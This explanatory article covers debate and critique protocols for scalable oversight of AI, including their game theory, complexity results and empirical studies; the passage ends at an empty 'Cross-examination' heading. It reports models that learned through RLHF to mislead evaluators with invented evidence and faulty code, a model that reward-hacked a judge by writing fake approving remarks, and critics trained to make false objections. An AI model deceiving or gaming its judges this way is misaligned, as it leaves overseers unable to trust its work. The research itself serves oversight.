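# Debate and critique protocols for AI outputs and the incentives they give for truthful reporting

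## How do debate and critique protocols work, and what are they for?

Debate and critique protocols use one AI system to help check the output of another. One system gives an answer, a second attacks that answer or defends a rival one, and a judge reads the exchange and decides which side is right. The judge can be a person or a language model, and usually has less knowledge or skill than the two competing systems, called debaters. The verdict determines the debaters' rewards. A critique, the smallest part of such an exchange, is a statement of what is wrong with an output, meant to help a judge or to correct the output.

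Debate and critique protocols are part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for methods that let a supervisor evaluate work it could not evaluate unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the best-known protocol, debate, while at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that systems trained to win debates would learn to be honest, because honesty would be the easiest way to win.

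### The supervision problem

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a judge scores them, and each update to the model's weights makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people, mostly through a second model trained to predict their ratings. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does the scoring. Either way, the model learns to produce what the judge approves of. Approval tracks the truth well enough while the judge can tell good work from bad, but once the work is too hard to check, a wrong answer that looks right scores as well as a right one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that training then produces models that sound truthful whether or not they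 are.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this drift. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to check outputs from before and after the training. The evaluators had three minutes per question and ten per program. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering set-ups, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The question-answering models had learned to present invented or cherry-picked evidence, and the coding model had learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' quick tests. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The tight time limits probably made the evaluators easier to fool, so the effect may differ in size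 in other settings. But people who oversee stronger systems will also be short of time and skill relative to the work.

AI judges have the same weakness. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the only judge. Their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, includes a case in which the judge failed. In the problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters, in order, to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The model answered 128 because it assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. The correct count is 704, since the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may receive it at any point in the afternoon. The model had also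 written approving remarks into its answer in the voices of the judge and a critic, although no critic was present. The judge retraced the argument and approved it.

### From judging answers to judging arguments

Irving and colleagues ordered tasks by what a human supervisor can do. For the easiest tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour for the model to imitate. For harder tasks, the person can't demonstrate the behaviour but can recognise success, so their approval works as a training signal. For example, few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one.

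Asking a person to judge answers stops working when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for them to find. The person may still recognise the flaw once somebody points it out, so a developer can train a system to write critiques and ask the person to judge those. But a critique can also be mistaken in a way the person cannot see, and then they need a reply to the critique, and perhaps an answer to the reply. No fixed number of steps is enough for every question, so Irving and colleagues have two equally strong systems argue until they reach a point the person can settle.

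In the game described in "AI Safety via Debate", two debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements. A person reads everything and picks a winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and the first debater answers Alaska while the second answers Bali. Bali leads because it sounds warmer, until the first debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first debater now switches to Hawaii, it loses, because Bali has already beaten Alaska, its original answer.

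This debate follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments rather than covering all the merits of Alaska and Bali, and each debater has reason to steer that line towards the weakest point in the other's case. A few statements can therefore take the place of a very large argument, and Irving and colleagues proved an exact version of this for an idealised judge. With real judges, the scheme depends on what they called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They left that claim to be tested by experiment.

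"AI safety via debate" tested the idea on images, because the language models of 2018 could not sustain an argument. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Given six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time, and given four, 48.2%. In the debate version, two players saw the whole image. Each committed to a digit, one true and one false, and they took turns revealing pixels to the classifier, which then chose between the two digits. The true digit won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and on 85.2% with four. This was a fairly strict test, because the dishonest player could try all nine wrong digits and won the image if any of them succeeded. When the dishonest player did not have to name a digit in advance, and won whenever the classifier chose any wrong one, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels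 and 59.7% with four.

The experiment illustrated the idea but tested little of it. Unlike sentences, revealed pixels cannot be false. The players were not trained; a search program picked each move by playing out thousands of continuations against the same classifier that would judge the game. No person judged the games or had to follow an argument. The liar did best at passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because the rules let players reveal only inked pixels. An honest player therefore could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

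### One exchange, step by step

Kenton and colleagues had language models debate in a proposer-critic format, in which one debater (Alice) gives a solution and the other (Bob) responds to it. The proposer is given a mathematics problem and told that a critic will attack its work. It reasons in private, then writes a visible solution. The critic gets the problem and the visible solution, also reasons in private, and writes a critique under a word limit, which is 100 words in the case below. The judge, a weaker model that stays fixed during training, reads the problem, the solution and the critique. It does not get either side's private reasoning or the answer key, which the researchers reserved for measuring accuracy.

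One of their published exchanges turns on a single false step. Take positive numbers x, y and z, and write E for x/y + y/z + z/x and F for y/x + z/y + x/z. Given that E + F = 8, what is the smallest possible value of E times F? Since F is 8 − E, the product is 8E − E², and everything depends on which values E can take. The proposer observed that the three ratios in E are the roots of a cubic equation,

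t³ − Et² + (8 − E)t − 1 = 0.

The proposer correctly reasoned that a cubic can have three real roots only if its derivative has real roots, which requires E to be at least (−3 + √105)/2, about 3.62. The proposer then assumed that E can reach this bound and used it to compute a minimum of about 15.86.

The critic challenged that assumption. It wrote that the cubic has only one real root at the bound, so no x, y and z produce the proposer's minimum value of E. The judge could check this with a little algebra. If the cubic had three real roots at the bound, all three would coincide. Their product is 1, so each would equal 1, and E would be 3 instead of 3.62. The judge ruled for the critic.

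The judge gives its verdict eight times independently. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The payoff is constant-sum because the two rewards always add up to 1, so one debater gains only what the other loses.

The judge in this exchange never found the true minimum, 22√11 − 57 (about 15.97). Because of the critique, the judge only had to check one claim instead of solving the problem. A critique won't always make the job this much easier, because the judge has to rule on the final answer, and a faulty derivation can still end in the right number. As Kenton and colleagues note, a judge who accepts that a step is wrong may then have to work out the answer alone.

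The critic's reward doesn't depend on being right either, since it rises whenever the judge rejects a solution, good or bad. In another exchange, the proposer correctly solved a problem about logarithms in a geometric sequence, and the critic claimed that the solution handled a zero first term in a contradictory way. The judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that the critic may lie. The protocol can also give the proposer a turn to rebut the critique before the judge votes.

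### Two-answer debate and consultancy

The proposer-critic format puts one answer on trial. In a two-answer debate each debater defends its own answer and the judge picks the better one. Michael and colleagues ran debates of this kind with people as debaters. The questions concerned science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Each question came with one right and one wrong answer, and chance decided who defended which. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns, and could back their claims with short quotations that the software marked as genuine. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to go on. The judge's score was

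log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. This rule rewards honest probabilities, and it rewards stopping once another round would reveal too little.

In the 2018 proposal, debaters choose what to argue and may agree. Experimenters instead assign sides, to guarantee a disagreement and measure how often the correct side wins. Current models do not always keep to their assigned side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had to instruct the debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* to argue consistently, because models tuned to be truthful might otherwise end up arguing the same position in different words.

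Researchers usually measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. Their consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. It had twice a debater's space per turn, so that the judge read as much argument per round as in a debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added a simpler baseline, direct question-answering, in which the judge answers without help.

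Papers define consultancy differently, so debate's margin over it is hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers used. A consultant told to lie half the time is a weak baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removes that handicap by having the proposer always present its own solution. The critic is free to agree, and consultancy is the same setup without the critic. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) controls for a different factor, which is that debate might help simply by showing the judge both sides. In its "double consultancy", the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate sees the other's case, so any advantage that debate keeps over this version must come from refutation.

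The debaters' advantage over the judge also varies. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) distinguish debaters who are more capable than the judge from debaters who only have information the judge lacks, such as the text of a story. Hiding text is easy to arrange in an experiment, but it is a rough substitute for the case that motivates the work, where the judge can see everything and still cannot follow it.

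### Multi-agent debate

"Debate" has a different meaning in research on multi-agent debate, where several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and then usually vote. No judge rewards a copy for winning, and the purpose is to get a more accurate answer to the question at hand. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that most of the accuracy gain comes from the vote. Five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 76.9% accuracy over seven benchmarks with a simple majority vote and no discussion, compared with 73.8% for the best form of discussion and 72.1% for a single copy.

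They also offered an explanation. Suppose every copy has a 60% chance of giving the right answer. On average, 60% of the answers it reads will be right, so if it shifts its belief in proportion to what it reads, its expected chance of answering correctly stays at 60%. Their model counts answers and leaves out the content of the arguments, so it has little bearing on protocols in which a critic must show a judge a specific error.

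### Training on debates and running them

The 2018 proposal uses debates to supply the rewards for training a model. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues likewise keep only the proposer's first response after training and discard the critic and any rebuttal. The debate is there to make the training signal accurate. Human judges would be too slow and expensive for the number of debates that training requires. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, while Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current AI systems to judge the next generation, with people writing the rules of the debate and auditing the results.

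Many experiments skip the training and run debates with fixed models, which researchers call inference-only debate. For example, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for three turns each and showed the transcripts to human and AI judges. Such a study can measure whether the judge decides more accurately after reading a debate, but it cannot show what debaters would learn if their rewards depended on that judge over thousands of updates, including how to exploit its errors. Success in training is also measured differently, by the quality of the proposer's answers, which can improve even while the critic's arguments are poor.

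Theorists have also mostly studied the game. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work analysed two debaters facing a known judge and largely ignored the learning. They treat debate training as an online learning problem, in which a learner improves from a stream of cases, and find that adversarial debate is sometimes not the best way to learn from a judge. For those situations, they define a cooperative version of the protocol.

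## When is telling the truth the winning strategy?

Training pushes a debater towards whatever earns the most reward, so a debater will stay honest only if honesty pays. A very small two-answer debate shows when it does. Two debaters choose answers at the same moment, and each can pick the true answer or one particular false one. If the answers differ, they argue and the judge picks a winner, who receives 1 while the loser receives −1. If the answers match, both receive 0. Let p be the probability that the judge sides with the true answer when it meets the false one. A debater's expected payoffs are then:

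| | Opponent tells the truth | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Tell the truth** | 0 | 2p − 1 |
| **Lie** | 1 − 2p | 0 |

In this game, the judge's decision alone determines the score, with 1 point gained for a win and 1 lost for a loss. If a truthful debater beats a liar with probability p, the truthful debater's expected score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. When p is 0.6, the truthful debater expects 0.2 and the liar −0.2. Honesty is then the dominant strategy, because it scores higher whatever the opponent does. When p is 0.4, the signs flip and lying is dominant.

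Most questions have many wrong answers, and a dishonest debater can pick the most convincing one. Telling the truth is therefore the winning strategy only if the true answer wins more than half the time against every false answer. If it easily beats nine false answers but wins only 45% of debates against a tenth, a debater facing an honest opponent does best by giving the tenth.

If truth beats every lie more than half the time, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to tell the truth, because a debater that sometimes lied would lose on average to one that never did. Honesty still may not be the dominant strategy. Suppose truth beats a weak lie 60% of the time, while a flashier lie beats the same weak lie 90% of the time. Against an opponent who keeps telling the weak lie, the flashier lie wins more often than the truth. This makes no difference at equilibrium, but it could matter early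 in training, when opponents still lie.

### Why truth might not win

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the small game, this means that p exceeds one half when both sides argue well. No theorem guarantees this, because p depends on the judge, the length of the debate and the debaters' skill. A much stronger debater may tell lies that its opponent cannot refute, which is one reason to let two copies of the same model debate each other.

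Truth may have little persuasive force of its own. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, instructed to argue for a particular answer. Advisers arguing for the truth did better only when the participant started out very confident. The questions were deliberately hard, with two options each and an average accuracy of 47% in a pre-test, so the right answers had no intuitive appeal. Nobody argued against the adviser, so the experiment did not measure p. It does suggest that if p is above one half on questions like these, the opponent's refutations are the main reason.

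Judges respond to style as well as refutation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective puzzle, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias in human judgment, for example by padding them or adding jargon. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. If truth would win 55% of plain debates, the same shift against it would lower that to about 46%, and honesty would no longer be the winning strategy. An honest debater can use the same tricks, so this doesn't prove that lying is the better strategy. The researchers also kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge,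 so a typical attempt at manipulation may have a smaller effect.

A proof in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) suggests that a judge can't solve the problem by allowing for the debaters' motives, at least when debaters can say anything without penalty. If their statements carry no information, the judge does best to ignore them, and if the judge ignores them, the debaters have no reason to make them informative. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. In the worst case, the judge of a zero-sum debate makes as many mistakes as it would with no debate. Debate is guaranteed to help only if the facts limit what a liar can say or get away with.

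Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, assume that the judge can verify every argument. In their example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have tended to go with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 historical cases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other. Two economists know all the cases and argue for opposite sides, but the politician has time to check only four cases from each. Both economists can produce four supporting cases, so the politician can't tell from them which side has more support overall.

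The politician can still do well by announcing in advance a random ranking of every possible set of four cases and promising to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 sets and the one with 8 can form 70, so the weaker side holds the top-ranked set only about 0.2% of the time. Although the ranking is unrelated to wages, it favours whoever has more cases to choose from. This method works only if the politician keeps the promise and the right side has more verifiable arguments.

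### Kovařík and Carey's debate game

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, replaced the single number p with a model of the argument. In their debate game, both debaters know the true state of the world. They hear a question, choose answers simultaneously, then take turns making arguments. The judge makes one check on the world and assigns payoffs that sum to zero. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome, and its distance from the truth is the debate's error. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always results in zero error.

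Feature debate is a simple model of debate. The world is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for some quantity f, also between 0 and 1, that depends on them. Each argument reveals one feature, and each debater has N turns. The judge could check any single feature, so lying about one would never help a debater. The model therefore allows only true statements, and a debater can mislead only by choosing which features to reveal.

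After all 2N arguments, the judge estimates f as its average value given the revealed features, taking no account of the debaters' reasons for choosing them. Call this estimate e and the two answers a₁ and a₂. The first debater's payoff is

|e − a₂| − |e − a₁|,

and the second debater's is the negative of that. Whoever is closer to the judge's final estimate comes out ahead.

The debater with the higher answer therefore tries to push e up, and the other tries to push it down. Let L be the estimate under best play when the first speaker pushes up and the second pushes down, and let U be the estimate when they swap directions. L is never greater than U, because the second speaker has the advantage of replying. Kovařík and Carey proved that the optimal answers are exactly those from L to U. If a coin toss decides who speaks first, a debater's expected payoff is proportional to how much farther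 the opponent's answer is from this interval than the debater's own answer. An answer inside the interval is therefore best whatever the opponent answers.

The truth is an optimal answer only if it lies in the interval. Even then, other answers in the interval earn the same reward, so the error can be as large as the distance from the truth to the farther end of the interval.

With enough rounds, the truth is the only optimal answer. Suppose f depends on at most N features and each debater has N turns. Either debater can reveal all of those features, whatever the opponent does. The judge then knows the exact answer, so neither side can move the estimate away from it, and L and U both equal the truth.

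### Three coin flips

The result can fail if the debate is even one round too short. Suppose three of the features are fair coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd (1 for odd, 0 for even). All three coins came up heads, so the correct answer is 1.

If each debater has two turns, the honest debater answers 1 and reveals two of the heads. Its opponent answers ½ and stalls by revealing two irrelevant features. The judge knows two of the three coins, but the third is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the estimate is still ½, as it would be with one turn or none. The honest debater's payoff is |½ − ½| − |½ − 1| = −½, and its opponent gains ½. With three turns, the honest debater can reveal all three coins, which raises the estimate to 1 and reverses the payoffs.

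With fewer than three turns, the only optimal answer is ½, which is off by ½ however the coins fall. This failure is fairly mild, because the judge is left undecided rather than believing something false. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to admit ignorance when a question is too hard for the debate to settle, provided they can defend the admission, and an answer of ½ comes close to that.

On other questions, the judge can end up confidently wrong. Suppose the question is whether three features all equal 1, and the judge initially thinks each is probably 0. If all three equal 1, the honest debater has to show all three, while its opponent only has to avoid mentioning them. When each debater gets two turns, the judge ends up almost sure of the false answer.

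A dishonest debater can also stall with misleading evidence. Kovařík and Carey describe questions where one fact seems to refute the true answer until a second fact explains it away. The dishonest side can raise the problem in one turn, and the honest side needs one or more turns to answer it. If the debate ends first, the judge is left with the wrong impression.

Debate does better when each argument is a separate piece of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. The judge can then add up the arguments' strengths, measured in log-odds, the scale on which independent evidence adds. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, with ten arguments of strength 1 for the true answer and two of strength 3 for the false one. If the judge hears all the evidence, the true answer leads by 4, which is a probability of about 98%. But with only two turns each, the honest side presents a total strength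 of 2 against 6, and the judge gives the true answer a probability of about 2%. The sides are tied after six turns each, and the true answer leads after seven. Debate length can therefore decide which answer wins even when every statement is true and nobody stalls.

Feature debate leaves out one of the main reasons to expect debate to work. Its debaters only reveal small facts, whereas real debaters can make broad claims, such as "that brown patch is the dog's ear", and then have to stay consistent with them. Kovařík and Carey expected such commitments to help the honest side, since it's easier to stay consistent when describing the real world.

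### The advantage of speaking last

The last speaker can make a bold claim knowing that nobody will rebut it. In feature debate, when both debaters' answers are optimal, the second speaker gains the difference between them. For example, suppose the optimal answers run from 0.3 to 0.7, and the debaters answer 0.4 and 0.6. If the debater who said 0.6 speaks second, the judge ends at 0.7 and that debater gains 0.2. If the other debater speaks second, the judge ends at 0.3 and that debater gains 0.2.

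Kovařík and Carey suggest treating a large change in payoffs when the speaking order is swapped as a warning sign. The interval of optimal answers must then be wide, and at least one of those answers misses the truth by at least half the interval's width. But a small change doesn't show that the answers are accurate. In the coin-flip debate with two turns, the interval contains only ½, so the order makes no difference, yet the answer is still wrong.

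The order of turns also affects who wins in experiments. In the digit game of Irving and colleagues, the second player can copy any winning strategy of the first by ignoring the first move. With four pixels and a liar who did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest player won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. Older language models have also favoured later speakers when judging debates. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured the side that spoke last. In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged debates among four teams and always picked one of the two that spoke in the second half, usually the last.

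People may instead favor the side that speaks first. In the detective study by Liu and colleagues, participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, and the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. Differences between the stories could therefore explain part of the gap.

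Choosing the speaking order at random makes the game fair to the debaters, but it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate, because the advantage from speaking order becomes random error. Irving and colleagues also suggested simultaneous statements, two debates with the order reversed, or extra points for the disadvantaged side. The order can't be randomised when one debater proposes a solution and the other criticises it, since the critic needs something to criticise, and adding a rebuttal only gives the proposer the last word.

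### Whose honesty do the payoffs reward?

In the symmetric game from the start of this section, both debaters choose their own answers. Irving and colleagues stressed that no player in such a game is forced to lie or assigned to fool the judge. If p exceeds one half against every lie, the payoffs reward honest answers from both debaters. But two honest debaters give the same answer, so the judge has no disagreement to settle. The judge can still reward whichever debater explains the answer better, but nobody tests whether it is right. The judge sees the same agreement when both debaters share a mistaken belief.

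When experimenters assign the sides instead, one debater has to defend the false answer and earns its reward by doing so convincingly. These payoffs reward skill at arguing either side rather than honesty, because neither debater can change its answer. The true side's win rate still gives an estimate of p. If the true side beats every liar, a debater free to choose its answer would do best to choose the truth.

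That estimate can be off, because a model's own opinions affect how well it argues. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studied subjective questions and found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. If this carries over to factual questions, debates with assigned sides will overstate the strength of whichever answer the models already believe, whether or not it is true.

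In their 2024 comparison of protocols, Kenton and colleagues tested a mixed protocol called open debate, in which one debater chooses an answer and the other has to argue against it. With two possible answers and the payoffs of the small game, the chooser earns 2p − 1 by picking the truth and 1 − 2p by picking the lie. Honesty therefore gains the chooser 4p − 2, twice what it gains against a truthful opponent in the symmetric game. Open debate also ensures that there is always a disagreement to judge, but the opponent has to argue for a falsehood whenever the chooser is right.

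The proposer-critic format that Kenton and colleagues used for training in 2026 has a similar imbalance. The critic receives 1 − r, where r is the proposer's reward. Suppose a judge accepts a correct solution 90% of the time when the critic concedes and 70% of the time when the critic objects. The critic's average reward is then 0.1 for conceding and 0.3 for raising a false objection. Conceding earns a higher reward only if the judge is so good at spotting false objections that they make acceptance more likely than a concession would. The researchers had told some critics to confirm correct work, but training on this reward overrode the instruction.

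In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic can agree with the proposer, and both can win or both can lose. The experiments involved no training, but suppose a developer trained the critic with a reward of 1 whenever the verdict matched its position. The critic would then have good reason to agree with correct solutions, but its incentive to expose errors in wrong ones could weaken. For example, if exposing an error persuades the judge 70% of the time, but the judge accepts the same error 85% of the time when both debaters endorse it, the critic gets a higher average reward by endorsing the error.

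This payoff rewards the critic for predicting the verdict, so it encourages honesty only where the judge is already reliable. It also gives the two debaters a shared interest in getting wrong answers accepted. Constant-sum payoffs prevent this within a single debate. In Kenton and colleagues' training study, preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

When payoffs depend only on who wins, a debater who is losing has little to lose by gambling, just as a Go player who is behind may start a risky fight. The gamble may be a subtle but valid objection or a wild accusation. Irving and colleagues suggested having the judge award a graded score instead, so that debaters would have a reason to avoid gambles that make the average result worse.

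### If only the proposer has to be honest

One defense of the constant-sum critic is that its honesty doesn't matter, because developers discard it after training and the payoffs only need to make the proposer honest. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) likewise defines a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads the answering debater to be correct on almost all questions.

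The reply has some merit, because the proposer's incentive to be right depends on the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions. Suppose that without a critic the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions and 85% of wrong ones. Being right then raises the proposer's chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points. A critic that attacks everything might lower those rates to 60% and 20%. The judge would reject many more correct solutions, but being right would now raise the chance of acceptance by 40 points. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it. The judge's verdicts became less accurate, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

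Relying on the proposer alone has several costs:

- Nobody can take the critiques at face value, so the trained critic is a poor tool for checking work after training.
- Correct solutions lose reward to false objections, which makes the training signal noisier. If false objections work as well against correct solutions as real ones do against wrong solutions, the gap closes and the proposer has no reason to be right.
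- When one model plays both roles, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the developer is also training the honest proposer to make misleading attacks.

A different protocol might avoid the trade-off. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that under their protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters on every individual question. The earlier prover-estimator protocol guarantees honest answers only on average across questions, and under it the critic's winning reply to a dishonest proposer may depend on exactly how the proposer cheats.

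In the new protocol, the proposer must break its claim into smaller ones. The critic can then contest one of these, or win outright by showing that a few errors among them could overturn the conclusion. The proof assumes the judge rules correctly on the smallest claims, so it does not account for the biases that Liu and colleagues measured. It also covers only questions that can be broken down so that a few errors would not overturn the conclusion. If the proposer argues coin by coin that a thousand flips gave an odd number of heads, a mistake about any one coin would reverse the answer. An honest proposer would therefore lose to the critic's objection even if it had reported every coin correctly.

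## How can a judge settle a long argument by checking a small part of it?

A judge can settle a long argument quickly if the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until it comes down to one small claim. Suppose a company's ledger has 1,024 entries that total $600,000, but a proposer says they total $610,000. The judge doesn't have time to add up the whole ledger, but can add two numbers and look up a single entry.

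The proposer splits the ledger into two halves of 512 entries and gives a total for each, say $300,000 and $310,000. The judge checks that these add up to $610,000. The first half actually totals $290,000, so the critic disputes it, and the proposer has to split that half into two groups of 256. After ten splits only one entry remains. The judge looks it up, and the critic wins if the proposer's figure is wrong.

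This method catches any false total because at least one part of a false total must also be false. If both half-totals were true, they would add up to $600,000. They add up to $610,000, so at least one is false. The same reasoning applies to every later split, so the critic can always follow a false figure down to a single entry, whether the proposer puts the whole $10,000 error in one entry or adds about $10 to every entry. When the original total is true, the proposer can give true figures at every split, and the critic loses whichever halves it picks.

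The judge does ten additions and one look-up. Doubling the length of the ledger adds only one split, so a million entries need 20 splits and a billion need 30.

But the critic has to know which half is false. If the proposer hides the error in one entry and the critic picks halves at random, the critic will find it in only one of every 1,024 debates on average. A false argument is called obfuscated when neither debater can feasibly find its flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* tries to solve this problem. The judge must also be able to check the last entry reliably. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

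Irving and colleagues describe a similar debate about how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. It ends when the judge checks whether a single number is prime. The method also works for a long sequence of steps. To defend a claim about the state of a simulation after a million steps, the proposer gives the state after 500,000. The critic disputes either the first half or the second, and they repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree about a single step.

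### What optimal debate can decide

Computer scientists describe savings like these with complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n². For a question 100 symbols long, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ, which grows exponentially, is a 31-digit number.

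The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP contains the questions for which an algorithm can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer. In Sudoku, for example, a completed grid is easy to check but can be hard to find. PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves, because an algorithm can try every line of play in turn and reuse the same memory for each. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much harder questions.

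Irving and colleagues matched these classes to forms of supervision. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer questions in P, and a judge who checks a proof supplied by one AI system can handle NP. In a debate with one statement from each side, the proposer has a winning strategy if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

Here q is the question, x the proposer's statement, y the critic's reply and H the judge's verdict, where 1 means the judge accepts. The formula means that the proposer can make a statement that the judge will accept whatever the critic replies. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE with a judge that runs in polynomial time.

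An algorithm with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible memory states, so it can run for about that many steps without repeating itself. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but halving the run 300 times leaves a single step. The judge reads about 300 snapshots of the memory, each 300 bits long, and checks that one step. PSPACE is also the upper limit for this kind of debate, because an algorithm can work out who would win by exploring the possible debates one at a time, using only enough memory for one transcript.

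### What the result assumes

The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the 300-bit example, an honest critic would have to know the state of the memory after 2²⁹⁹ steps. Li and colleagues note that the critic must identify which of the proposer's claims is false, which may take far more computation than making the claims did. Irving and colleagues called their result an analogy and did not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They took it to mean that a weak judge need not limit a system trained through debate.

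The result also assumes a judge who never gets the last step wrong. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, which is called belief bias, and they may lose track of a long debate. In theory, a judge who can follow only three statements at a time can still settle a debate of 100 statements, as long as each step can be checked locally, but Irving and colleagues thought people might make more mistakes this way.

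Some steps will involve concepts the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Suppose both debaters agree that a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that there is only one forgetful functor, and that it has only one left adjoint. A judge who doesn't know what any of these words mean can still see that there is only one free functor. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether people could do this reliably, or whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looked logical.

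Many arguments are also harder to split than a ledger. A ledger's total is the sum of its two halves, so an error in the total must come from one of them. But when someone weighs several kinds of evidence by judgment, there may be no agreed rule for combining them, so the debaters can agree about every part and still disagree about the whole.

### Why the judge needs a critic

Like debate, interactive proofs can decide every problem in PSPACE, as complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s. In these proofs, a verifier questions a single untrusted prover. But they need an exact mathematical description of the computation, which isn't available for human judgment, because a protocol has access to a person's answers but not to the process that produces them.

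Chen, Kalai and Xi explain in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) why a single prover is not enough in general. If a conclusion depends on every one of a thousand human judgments, the verifier has to check them all, because nothing shows which one the prover misreported. In the ledger example, without a critic to show where to look, a judge who checked 50 random entries would find a single false one only about 5% of the time.

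Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, at least one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They designed single-prover protocols for conclusions that would still hold if some of the judgments behind them were wrong. For example, suppose a conclusion would change only if more than 5% of those judgments were wrong. A dishonest prover then has to misreport more than 5% of them to change it, and 60 random checks will catch at least one false report about 95% of the time. The full protocols are more complicated, because the verifier also has to confirm that the prover asked the right questions.

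This is an alternative when there is plenty of evidence and no single item is decisive. It doesn't help when one small error can decide the outcome, such as a misplaced comma that ruins a contract.

### Cross-examination

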